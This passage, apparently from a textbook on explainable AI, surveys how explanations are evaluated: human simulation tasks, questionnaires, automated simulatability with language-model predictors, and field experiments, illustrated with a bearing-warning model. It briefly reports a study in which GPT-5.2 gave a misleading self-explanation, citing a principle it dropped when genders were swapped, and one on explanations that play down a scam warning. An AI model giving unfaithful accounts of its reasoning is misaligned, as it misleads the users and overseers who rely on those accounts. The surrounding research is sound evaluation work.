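In a *forced-choice* test, participants see two explanations of the same output and pick the one they judge better. For the bearing warning, the pair could be an attribution from SHAP and one from LIME, shown in the same layout and in random order so that position doesn't influence the choice. The score is the share of choices that each method wins. A control group without explanations would have nothing to choose between, so the researcher compares the result with chance. If 100 people chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 61 to 39 would occur less than 4 percent of the time. A useful check is to include some pairs in which one list has its numbers shuffled among the sensors. If participants pick the shuffled list as often as the real one, their preference between SHAP and LIME means little.

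Doshi-Velez and Kim regard forced choice as a basic, quantitative test of face validity. It measures plausibility, so a volunteer who knows that hot bearings are dangerous may prefer a list with temperature at the top, regardless of what the model relies on. Forced choice is therefore best suited to questions of presentation, such as whether people prefer a bar chart or a sentence, once a researcher has established that both convey the same correct information.

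### Predicting the model's output

In *forward simulation*, a participant receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, such as whether it raised a warning. The score is the share of answers that match the model's output, "regardless of the true output" (Doshi-Velez and Kim). A control group answers the same questions without explanations. If the group with explanations scores higher, the explanations have conveyed something about how the model behaves, which is what simulatability means.

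Participants are scored on whether they predict the model's output, even when the model is wrong about the bearing. Suppose a loose sensor gives a high vibration reading on a healthy machine, and the model raises a warning. A participant who answers "warning" has simulated the model correctly, while an engineer who spots the loose sensor and answers "no warning" gets the item wrong despite being right about the machine.

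If the model is right in 90 cases out of 100, someone who judges bearings perfectly but knows nothing about the model will correctly predict 90 percent of its outputs, and a researcher could mistake that expertise for the effect of a good explanation. If the test cases contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, the same person will score 50 percent, no better than guessing.

The test items must also not reveal the model's output. A SHAP attribution does so by construction, because anyone who sees the average prediction and the contributions on the plant's screen can add them up to get the 71 percent. They could do this just as well if the list credited the wrong sensors, as long as the total was the same. Written explanations can also reveal the output, since a sentence like "the bearing is running dangerously hot" leaves little doubt about the prediction.

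*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a procedure that keeps explanations out of the test phase. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions. They then predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next, they study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the same new inputs again. Each participant serves as their own control, and the measure is the improvement from the first round of predictions to the second. Some of that improvement may come from studying the examples twice, and a second group that completed both rounds without explanations would show how much.

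Leakage matters less when the explanation is a set of general rules, because the test is then whether participants can find the rule that applies and use it to work out the output. A good result shows that people can follow the rules, but not that the rules describe the model faithfully. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count a test for topic models, which are programs that find themes in a collection of texts, as forward simulation. Participants have to tell the model's real output from a corrupted version, which they can do only if they understand the real output.

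### Predicting the effect of a change

In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the participant says what must change in the input to produce a different output, and the researcher can check the answer by running the model. In another version, the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the task to compare feature attributions put into words with the reasons that language models write for their own answers. A control group sees the same inputs and outputs but no explanation.

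Participants can already see the original output, so an explanation of it can reveal little more of the answer. Counterfactual explanations are an exception because they can state the answer directly. Someone who has just read that there would have been no warning at 3 millimetres per second can answer a question about that value without understanding the system. Researchers also need to balance the answers, because if most changes leave the output the same, a participant can do well by answering "no change" every time.

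A good result suggests that the explanation conveys where the model's decision changes near a given case. This is hard to convey, as the simplified pump model shows. This morning's risk is 0.90, the warning appears at 0.60, and vibration's Shapley value is 0.50. Suppose a reader is asked whether the warning would remain if vibration fell from 1 to 0.45. A sensible reader would subtract 55 percent of vibration's 0.50 from the risk, get about 0.63 and answer yes. The model computes 0.57, so the correct answer is no. The Shapley value is calculated correctly, but it splits the extra risk that vibration and heat produce together between the two inputs, and a reader who sees only the totals cannot work out how large that extra risk is.

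### How much an explanation can contain

With the three tasks, researchers can vary one feature of an explanation at a time, and Doshi-Velez and Kim offered hypotheses about which features matter. They call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks*. The term comes from research on memory. People remember the letters CIAFBINSA much more easily when they are grouped as CIA, FBI and NSA. In the plant, a chunk might be a raw reading, a concept such as "imbalance" that combines several readings, or a past failure shown as an example.

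They suggest that the kind and number of chunks matter. Structure may matter too, for instance when an explanation defines a concept and then uses it in a rule. They also ask whether people cope better with chunks that combine in simple ways, and how well people understand uncertainty.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested some of these ideas with rules about aliens. Participants saw observations about an alien, rules describing its tastes, and a recommended meal, and had to decide whether the meal was consistent with the rules. The researchers chose aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, so the experiments test whether people can use rules of a certain form, not whether an algorithm produces good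 ones. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452.

Narayanan and colleagues call this task "verification". In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) kept the alien scenario and added forward simulation, in which participants recommended a meal themselves, and counterfactual simulation, in which they decided whether changing one observation would alter the verdict on a meal. The analysis included 367 of the 900 people recruited.

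Both teams varied the number of lines in the rules, the number of terms in each conclusion, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition recurred. They also compared rules that named a concept and defined it on a separate line against rules that spelled it out wherever it was needed. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: meals | Narayanan and colleagues: medicines | Lage and colleagues: meals | Lage and colleagues: medicines |
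|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in the conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concept spelled out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down most consistently. The effects of extra terms and repetitions were mostly too small to distinguish from chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The large negative numbers surprised both teams, who had expected a named concept to save time. Names may have made the rules harder to scan because readers had to look up the definitions on another line.

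An engineer who already knows what "imbalance" means doesn't need to look up a definition. The experiments measured how much harder the task became when readers had to use concepts they had just met, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim expected experts to have chunks of their own. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity would change the result. They also cite earlier work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. It would therefore be rash to remove technical terms from an engineer's screen on the basis of the alien experiments.

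Accuracy varied much less than time, probably because both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Both teams also excluded people who failed the practice questions. This removed participants who were rushing for the money, but it may also have removed some who found the rules hard to use. The 2019 results come from the 41 percent who remained.

In the experiments on length, Lage and colleagues found that participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on forward simulation, and got more of them wrong. A developer who tests only forward simulation may therefore overestimate how well people can answer an operator's "what if" questions.

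*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, treats interpretability as a property that researchers cannot set or measure directly. They can only vary factors that may influence it and record outcomes that it may affect. The study varies the number of features a model uses and whether people can see its internal workings. It measures how well people simulate the model, how far they depart from its predictions, and whether they notice its errors. As Lage and colleagues report, people predicting house prices found longer explanations and black-box models harder to simulate, even after many examples. Measuring the three outcomes separately is sensible because a person may be able to reproduce a model's output without noticing that it is absurd.

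### Highlights in the wrong place

Later experiments have moved from made-up rules to more realistic work decisions. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants first saw a message with an AI system's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". They then saw a picture of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of them was faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked where the system had supposedly found the fault. The other half, without the box, served as the control.

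The researchers simulated the AI system, making up its verdicts and placing the highlighting boxes by hand so that they could decide how often each was wrong. The verdict and the box were both correct in 70 percent of cases. In another 10 percent, the verdict was correct but the explanation was wrong, because the box surrounded an intact bar while the fault was elsewhere. The system missed a fault in 10 percent of cases and raised a false alarm in the remaining 10 percent. Thirty people from a university's participant pool took part in each of two experiments. The second used even lighting and only the type of fault that had proved hardest to see.

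| Case | Errors without box, experiment 1 | With box | Errors without box, experiment 2 | With box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found, box correct | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault found, box misplaced | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, no box | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False alarm, box on an intact bar | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

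Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. A correct box nearly eliminated errors in the harder experiment, while a misplaced one made people overlook more than half of the faults, even though the message correctly labeled the chocolate as faulty.

Eye tracking helps to explain why. When the box was misplaced, participants in the second experiment searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54 percent of these trials, compared with 75 percent without a box. Many seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong there and concluded that the mould was fine. But individuals differed widely, and only a few stopped searching almost completely.

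How much the boxes reduce errors overall depends on how often each kind of case occurs. Across all trials in the second experiment, they cut the error rate from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. If the five kinds of case count equally, the rates are 23.5 and 23.2 percent, and the benefit almost disappears. Two thirds of the moulds in the experiments contained a fault. In a factory where one in a hundred did, most decisions would be about intact chocolate, where the boxes saved time but had no measurable effect on errors.

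For faulty moulds that the system had flagged in the second experiment, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 cases, and a misplaced one caused about 25. The boxes would therefore reduce missed faults on such moulds unless more than 55 percent of them were misplaced, assuming that inspectors didn't become warier as mistakes grew more common. To use this figure, a developer needs to know how often the highlighting method points to the wrong place, so an automated check on the explanations is still necessary.

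Müller and colleagues had to replace one participant who had judged the AI instead of the chocolate, which is closer to simulation. The other participants had to judge the chocolate correctly. A test of this kind can reveal that an explanation leads people to wrong answers, which a simulation score would not show.

### Liking an explanation and deciding well

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, compared three styles of explanation in predictive process monitoring, which uses records of past business cases to predict how a case in progress will end. The styles were a list of feature importances from LIME, an if-then rule, and a counterfactual. The 179 participants, most of whom had no experience of the field, decided whether to accept or reject four loan applications. For each application, they saw the model's prediction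 and made a decision, then saw an explanation and decided again. Everyone saw the same model, but the researchers told some participants that it was 96 percent accurate and others that it was 63 percent accurate. Combining the three styles with the two stated accuracies made six groups of about 30.

Two of the model's four predictions were wrong, so someone who always followed it would get two decisions right. Before seeing any explanation, participants in every group agreed with the model in more than three cases on average.

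| Explanation | Correct decisions out of 4, "96 percent" group | Correct decisions out of 4, "63 percent" group | Satisfaction from 1 to 5, the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 2.14 before, 2.21 after | 2.13 before, 2.45 after | 3.66 and 3.39 |
| Rule | 2.27 before, 2.23 after | 2.39 before, 2.52 after | 3.80 and 3.61 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 before, 1.85 after | 2.39 before, 2.84 after | 3.41 and 3.19 |

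Participants liked the rules best and the counterfactuals least, but only counterfactuals led to a statistically significant improvement in decisions, with an average of 0.31 more correct out of four. Most of this improvement came from participants who believed the model was 63 percent accurate. Chae and colleagues suggest that these participants read the explanations more critically, and that the 96 percent accuracy label encouraged others to accept the predictions too readily.

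The improvement may not be entirely due to the explanations. Everyone received one before the second decision, so we cannot tell how many people would have corrected themselves just by thinking again. People in all three groups had this chance to reconsider, so the difference between the groups is some evidence for counterfactuals. But the groups already differed before they saw an explanation, and the test used only four loans. The researchers also added invented values for features such as income and credit score, half of them random, so sensible reasoning about an applicant could lead to the wrong answer.

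Two other results are weaker than they look. Feature importance reduced agreement with the model (p = 0.025), but Chae and colleagues ran 27 comparisons of this kind, and one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if explanations had no effect. They also conclude that counterfactuals increased agreement, but their tests do not support this. Agreement rose in one group and fell in the other, and neither change was significant.

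### What questionnaires measure

The explanation people like best may not lead to the best decisions, so satisfaction questions need careful wording. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Its questionnaire asks people who have used the system to rate statements about the explanation, for example that it has sufficient detail, seems complete, is useful to their goals, or lets them judge when to trust the system. A separate checklist, meant for independent researchers who did not build the system, covers the "goodness" of an explanation, such as its clarity and precision.

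The evidence for the satisfaction scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, on a scale from minus 1 to 1. The guideline they cite sets a minimum of 0.50. Answers to the different statements were consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.86, so the scale seems to measure a single attitude.

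Eight volunteers then rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00. The gap is large but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were also sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details. A scale that can identify such poor explanations may still fail to distinguish between two competent ones, which a developer choosing between SHAP and LIME needs to do.

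Trust is harder to interpret than satisfaction, because more of it is not always better. Hoffman and colleagues ask whether trust is *appropriate*, which a researcher can judge only by comparing it with how reliable the system is. A high trust rating from operators is good only if the system's warnings are usually right. In a study of decision aids for clinicians by Bussone and colleagues, cited by Lage and colleagues, very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much, so a researcher who collected only trust ratings would have recommended them. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

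Asking people whether they understand a system records only their impression of their own understanding. To find out what they have understood, researchers have to investigate what Hoffman and colleagues call the user's mental model, the person's own picture of how the system works. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that lead users to look for explanations, including "What will it do next?" and what it would have done if some input were different. Answering the first is forward simulation, and answering the second is counterfactual simulation. A plant could put these questions to operators and check their answers against the AI model's outputs, which would reveal more than asking them to rate how clear the screen seems.

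### Explanations that cite the right evidence and play it down

Ratings are more informative when the questions separate different qualities. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to evaluate explanations of why a message might be a scam. A detector classified the message, an attribution method picked out the words that had contributed most to the result, and a language model wrote an explanation. Some explanations agreed with the detector and interpreted the words as signs of danger. Others mentioned the same kind of evidence but played down the risk. For example, one message claimed that a bank account had been suspended and demanded an immediate update. The reassuring explanation mentioned both the suspension and the update, but described them as possibly a routine security procedure.

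Something similar could happen in the plant if a language model turned the attribution into a sentence. It might write, "Vibration and temperature are high, as is common after a restart." This mentions the two readings that drove the warning, but it also gives the operator a reason to ignore the warning. A check that only looked for the right sensors in the text would pass this explanation.

Twenty-eight people rated explanations on five scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind they were reading. Among explanations that used the detector's evidence, those that supported the warning averaged 4.27 for helpfulness, and those that weakened it averaged 3.00. The averages for grounding, meaning how far an explanation refers to specific cues in the message, were 3.89 and 3.66. An and colleagues describe a "grounding illusion", in which an explanation still seems well supported after its meaning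 has shifted. The two language models they used as judges showed a larger gap between grounding and the other qualities than the participants did.

The difference in grounding ratings was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the ratings stayed the same. The comparison within participants estimated a fall of 0.39 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.94 to a rise of 0.16. The ratings also depended little on whether an explanation used the detector's evidence. Among explanations that supported the warning, those written without that evidence scored 3.96 for grounding, slightly more than those written with it. Readers could see that the text mentioned details of the message, but they could not tell which details the detector had relied on.

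The human results don't fully support the word "misleading" in the title. Participants largely noticed that the weakened explanations were less helpful and less appropriate. The helpfulness question included how well the explanation conveyed why the message was risky, which revealed that it was risky. Participants never had to decide whether a message was a scam, so the experiment did not measure false reassurance. Measuring it would require asking people whether they would follow the link and comparing their answers with those of people who saw only the detector's warning.

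## Using language models in place of human subjects

Experiments with people are slow, and every new version of an explanation needs its own experiment, so researchers have begun to give the participants' task to language models. They usually choose simulation, because a program can mark the answers by running the model being explained. This kind of test is called *automated simulatability*.

### How the test works

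In the plant, a program would start with a past case, such as a morning when the bearing model raised a warning, and an explanation of that warning. It would pick a second set of readings that differs slightly from the first, and run the bearing model on it to get the correct answer. A language model, the *predictor*, receives the first readings, the warning and the second readings, and predicts whether the second readings also produced a warning. A fresh copy of the predictor gets the same material plus the explanation. The copies share no memory, so neither benefits from practice, as a person who answers the same questions twice might. After a few hundred cases, the program calculates

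simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The gain has less room to grow when the predictor already does well without help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 percentage points, and the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent, so the explanations removed a net 30 percent of the errors. A rise from 90 to 93 correct cases also gives 30 percent, and a fall from 90 to 87 gives minus 30 percent. When the starting accuracy is high, a change in a few cases can therefore produce a large normalised gain or loss.

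### Models that explain their own answers

Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, each of which explained its own answers. They turned seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas for a driverless car. In the other six, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, which avoids testing a model on patients who could not exist. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases and five language models as predictors.

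The explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models. Averaged over the predictors, accuracy was 64 to 75 percent without explanations and 70 to 82 percent with them. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Even perfect explanations would not have produced a normalised gain of 100 percent, because some models answer the same question differently at different times. One Qwen model had a normalised gain of 36 percent, and the highest possible for it was about 78 percent.

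Some failures do not show in the averages. On the moral dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. The normalised gain for gemma-3-12B-it was −30.4 percent on these dilemmas, with a 95 percent interval from −44.9 to −17.4, although its gain over all seven datasets was +33.7 percent. A developer who had tested the model only on medical questions would not have seen this failure.

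GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in one dilemma, where it had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little strong, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong even without the explanation.

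A positive gain shows that a text helps a predictor, but not that it helps because it reports what the model actually did. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced 1.7 to 4.3 points more normalised gain, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations still produced between 88 and 95 percent of the original gain, so most of the measured benefit did not require an explanation from the model in question. If the two models use similar criteria, a borrowed explanation can still be partly true of the original model.

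Some of the benefit also came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the explained model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors without explanations wrongly expected different answers 17 to 39 percent of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 percent. A person without this bias would benefit less. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, so the size of the gain depends on the person or model reading them. The ranking of the explained models varied less across predictors.

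### People and model judges

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this kind of test with both people and language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and a language model's answer. They then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and later with it. The 28 human participants were student volunteers, who saw explanations by GPT-4. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 as judges on a much larger set of questions.

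The people answered 63.4 percent of questions correctly, up from 61.4 percent. That is about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The judges seemed to benefit far more. The weaker judge gained about 31 points on average, and the stronger one about 15.

These gains are not comparable because the people had to guess every time, while the judges could say they were unable to. Hong and Roth counted this as an error. The table shows the effect for one set of GPT-4's explanations and follow-up questions. The last column is recalculated with a coin toss in place of each missing guess.

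| Judge | Cases attempted | Correct among those attempted | Correct among all | Correct among all, with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% → 91% | 84% → 88% | 48% → 81% | 69% → 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% → 92% | 86% → 88% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 85% |

About half of each judge's apparent gain disappears. The explanations mainly made the judges attempt more cases, much as they made the people more confident. The judges and the people still seem to differ on these follow-up questions, which GPT-4 wrote. The judges still gain 16 and 7 points, while the people, who answered a subset of the questions, went from 46 to 47 percent, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

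People and judges also disagreed about individual answers. They gave the same prediction in about 60 percent of cases, compared with about half expected from random answers. Explanations helped them on different kinds of question. People gained most, 6 points, when the follow-up question included extra background facts. The stronger judge gained only 1 or 2 points from GPT-4's explanations on those questions, because it already did well on them. It gained more than 20 points when a word such as "all" had been changed to "some". Someone who used the judge to choose the questions that best show an explanation's value would have chosen the wrong ones for people.

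### Good scores without the explanation

A language model learns a great deal from its training text, including that hot, shaking bearings fail, so it could predict most of the plant's warnings from the readings alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how seriously this can distort the results.

The study tested explanations of programs that classify texts, such as one that works out a person's profession from a short biography. The predictor read a description of the task and, in most versions, 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts. Some versions added explanations in the form of word attributions, written reasons, or "concepts", which are groups of words that summarise patterns inside the classifier. The classifier had got half of the texts wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer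 would score only 50 percent.

On several datasets, predictors scored above 70 percent when they knew only the task and the names of the classes, without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To score 70 percent, a predictor has to reproduce at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, which it can presumably do because the same ambiguous texts mislead both. On film reviews, the predictors more clearly classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given the same information, they matched the review's true opinion more than 90 percent of the time but agreed with the classifier about 50 percent of the time.

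Explanations added little to the predictors' scores. For three of the four predictors, concepts generally raised the score by one to three points, and written reasons did not reliably raise it. The fourth predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse with explanations. The content of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. To describe how the classifier recognised dentists, one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence in favour, and another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against. Both methods averaged 71.2 percent on the group of professions that included dentists. Explicitly telling the predictors to imitate the classifier, even when they would disagree with it, generally lowered the scores.

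When Poché and colleagues tried to remedy this by hiding the class names, the test became one of working out what the labels meant. The predictor had to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1" and learn from the material what they stood for. The researchers included a deliberately empty explanation that only linked each label to its real name, such as Class 0 to "surgeon", and contained no information about how the classifier works. It scored 13.8 points more than no explanation and 2.2 points more than the best real method. With the names visible, the same explanation had added only 0.2 points.

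Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Include many cases in which the explained model is wrong, since general knowledge is least helpful there.
- Add an empty explanation that only reveals the labels, and distrust any ranking that it wins.
- Use several predictors, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
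- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot solve from what it already knows.

In the plant, the first of these would mean finding cases where the bearing model departs from what an engineer would expect. If the model has learned to associate failure with cold weather, the test should include healthy machines on cold mornings. A predictor that relies on general knowledge will predict no warning, and only an explanation that reveals the role of the weather will correct that prediction.

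These results do not prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. The predictors were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step before answering. A more capable model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also know more about the task. Mayne and colleagues found larger gains, perhaps because their predictors read an explanation of one case and then judged a very similar one, whereas the predictors here had to apply what they had learned to unrelated texts.

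Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, also object to testing on familiar tables of data, because a predictor can do well on them from general knowledge. They moved the test to a survival game, where knowing the game is not enough to predict what a particular program will do. They used three programs that had learned to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. A language model read each explanation and derived five predictions from it about altered situations, and the researchers ran the program to see which came true. Explanations from an ordinary system, which chose explanation tools and put their results into words, led to correct predictions only 17 percent of the time. When the system checked each claim against the program's behaviour before including it, the figure rose to 46 percent.

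### A proxy with a borrowed task

Automated simulatability uses a task from human-grounded evaluation but has no human subjects, so it is functionally-grounded under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions. The predictor's accuracy is a proxy, like a deletion score. It is a richer proxy because it depends on whether the explanation conveys something to a reader, even though the reader is a model.

This matters little if the claim is about faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues use predictors to detect information in a text, and predictors don't need to resemble people to do that. But the results with the 28 volunteers suggest that a claim that explanations help *users* should not rest on model judges. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues more generally that language models can complement human participants but cannot replace them.

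There is a more modest hope, that a language model might put explanations in the right order even if its scores are wrong. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two badly adjusted thermometers that still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Let hᵢ be people's average result with explanation i, and eᵢ the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The order of explanations i and j is safe if

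|eᵢ − eⱼ| < |hᵢ − hⱼ|

A language model's errors may be large as long as they are similar for each type of explanation. In an experiment that Kenny and colleagues repeated with language models, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. They were right 63.6 percent of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4 percent after causal ones and 59.0 percent with neither. If a language model scored 17 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 20 points too high with causal ones, its results would be 80.6 and 81.4 percent, which reverses the order. The argument therefore works best for explanations that differ greatly in their effect. The difference is probably smaller for a plant that is choosing between SHAP and LIME.

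Kenny and colleagues tried 14 language models on adaptations of five published studies. In one of these studies, 70 healthcare professionals had edited a model's training data to make the model more accurate, using a dashboard about the data, one about the model, or a combination of the two. The combination had worked best and the dashboard about the model worst. For 12 of the 14 language models, the ranking of the three dashboards correlated positively with the human ranking, but the 95 percent interval for the correlation was entirely above zero for only five. Half of all possible rankings of three dashboards correlate positively with the human one, so a positive correlation from a single language model is weak evidence of agreement with people. Kenny and colleagues present the method as a complement to user testing.

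### Telling a model to be a manager

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) proposes using language models to simulate particular kinds of users, such as an AI engineer or a business strategist, because testing tailored explanations on every kind of real user is not feasible. It also notes that simulated users may not be a valid substitute for real ones, even if their results correlate with human results.

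*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to take the role of developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rate an explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. Overall, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's, which is fairly strong. However, an overall correlation can arise because everyone prefers a clear chart to a confusing one. A plant would need to know whether the simulated manager and developer differ in the same way as real managers and developers, which the overall correlation does not establish.

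Whatever role a language model is given, its ratings can also fail to reflect how well an explanation supports correct predictions. In the survival game experiment, a language model also rated the explanations for how informative, relevant and fluent they were. Explanations with and without checked claims received almost identical ratings, between 0.90 and 0.99 out of 1, although one kind led to correct predictions nearly three times as often. A simulated manager who rates an explanation for faithfulness is no better able to notice this difference.

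Direct tests of role-playing by language models give reasons for caution. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues on framing effects, in which people's choices change with the wording of a question. Economists should be less susceptible to these effects than laypeople, but only one of the language models reproduced this difference. The same description of a person also led to significantly different patterns of answers from one model to another. A plant that simulates its operators with a language model could therefore get different answers if it switched to another supplier's model.

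Experienced people may be especially hard to imitate. *PrivacySIM* (2026) compared simulated and real users' decisions about sharing personal data with AI systems, and found the lowest accuracy for people who used AI heavily. It suggests that the language models took experience as a sign of willingness to share, when these users may be more restrictive. But descriptions of people's attitudes to privacy improved the simulation of the most concerned users, so a detailed role can be better than none. A similar mistake in the plant would be to simulate a veteran operator as trusting the warning system because of long experience, when many real veterans have learned which warnings to ignore.

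Economists and privacy have little to do with maintenance, and a language model might do better with operators. But even a better model would not remove the need for the developer to know what to put in the prompt. A prompt can state that the operator has five minutes and that the furnace takes three days to restart only if the developer knows these things, and explanations are tested on operators partly to discover what the developer did not know to include. Repeated runs do not help either, because a hundred runs of one simulated operator still give only one operator's opinion, which may not be a real operator's. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) averages several runs of each model to get steadier answers, but as Kenny and colleagues point out, variation between runs is not the same as variation between people.

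Language models are more clearly useful for preparing an experiment with people. A developer can give a language model the planned questions without any explanations. If it predicts nearly all of the bearing model's outputs, an experienced engineer probably can too, and the questions won't be useful for testing whether an explanation helps. The developer can then replace them with harder ones before asking operators to give up part of a shift.

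## Testing explanations on professionals at work

An experiment with operators takes them away from their machines for part of a shift, so it should be designed to show whether the explanation made a difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues list four requirements. The task should be one that people will perform with the finished system, scored on outcomes that matter to the organisation. The data should come from where the system will run, and the participants should be the people who do the job. The comparison should isolate the effect of the explanation and include enough cases to detect it.

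### Separating the explanation from the AI

Suppose the plant has records of a few hundred past mornings, and later inspections showed which bearings were failing. A researcher randomly assigns each operator to one of three groups, or *arms*. The first arm sees only the sensor readings, the second also sees the model's probability of failure, and the third sees both of these and the attribution. With random assignment, large groups should be about equally skilled.

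If operators decide correctly in 70 percent of cases with the readings alone, 82 percent with the probability added and 83 percent with the attribution added as well, the explanation has added 1 point. Without the probability-only arm, the researcher would find a gain of 13 points and might credit all of it to the explanation.

In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the experiment did not test the doctors with the model but no explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped, if at all.

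The arm without AI is still worth including because an explanation may undo only part of the harm that a bad prediction does to people's judgement. People who see the explanation would then do better than those who see only the prediction, but worse than those who see neither.

Randomly assigning people to the arms of a study requires a sizeable workforce. With only three operators, the researcher has to randomise the cases instead and have everyone work in every arm. Operators can then carry what they learn in one arm into the next. An operator who has learned from fifty attributions that vibration matters most will still remember it when the attributions are removed. Varying the order of the arms helps, but it doesn't prevent this carry-over.

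The researcher should also count missed failures and needless stops separately. Suppose 10 bearings in 100 are failing. With the probability alone, operators miss 4 of them and stop 6 healthy machines. With the attribution, they miss 1 and stop 9. Operators make 10 errors in both arms, so accuracy is 90 percent in each, but the results are not equally good for the plant if a seized bearing wrecks a motor.

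Time matters because operators take time to read an explanation. If explanations make them slightly more accurate but twice as slow, plant managers may prefer the faster decisions made without explanations. Recording time also helps to show whether people improved because of what the explanation contained or just because they looked at the case for longer.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

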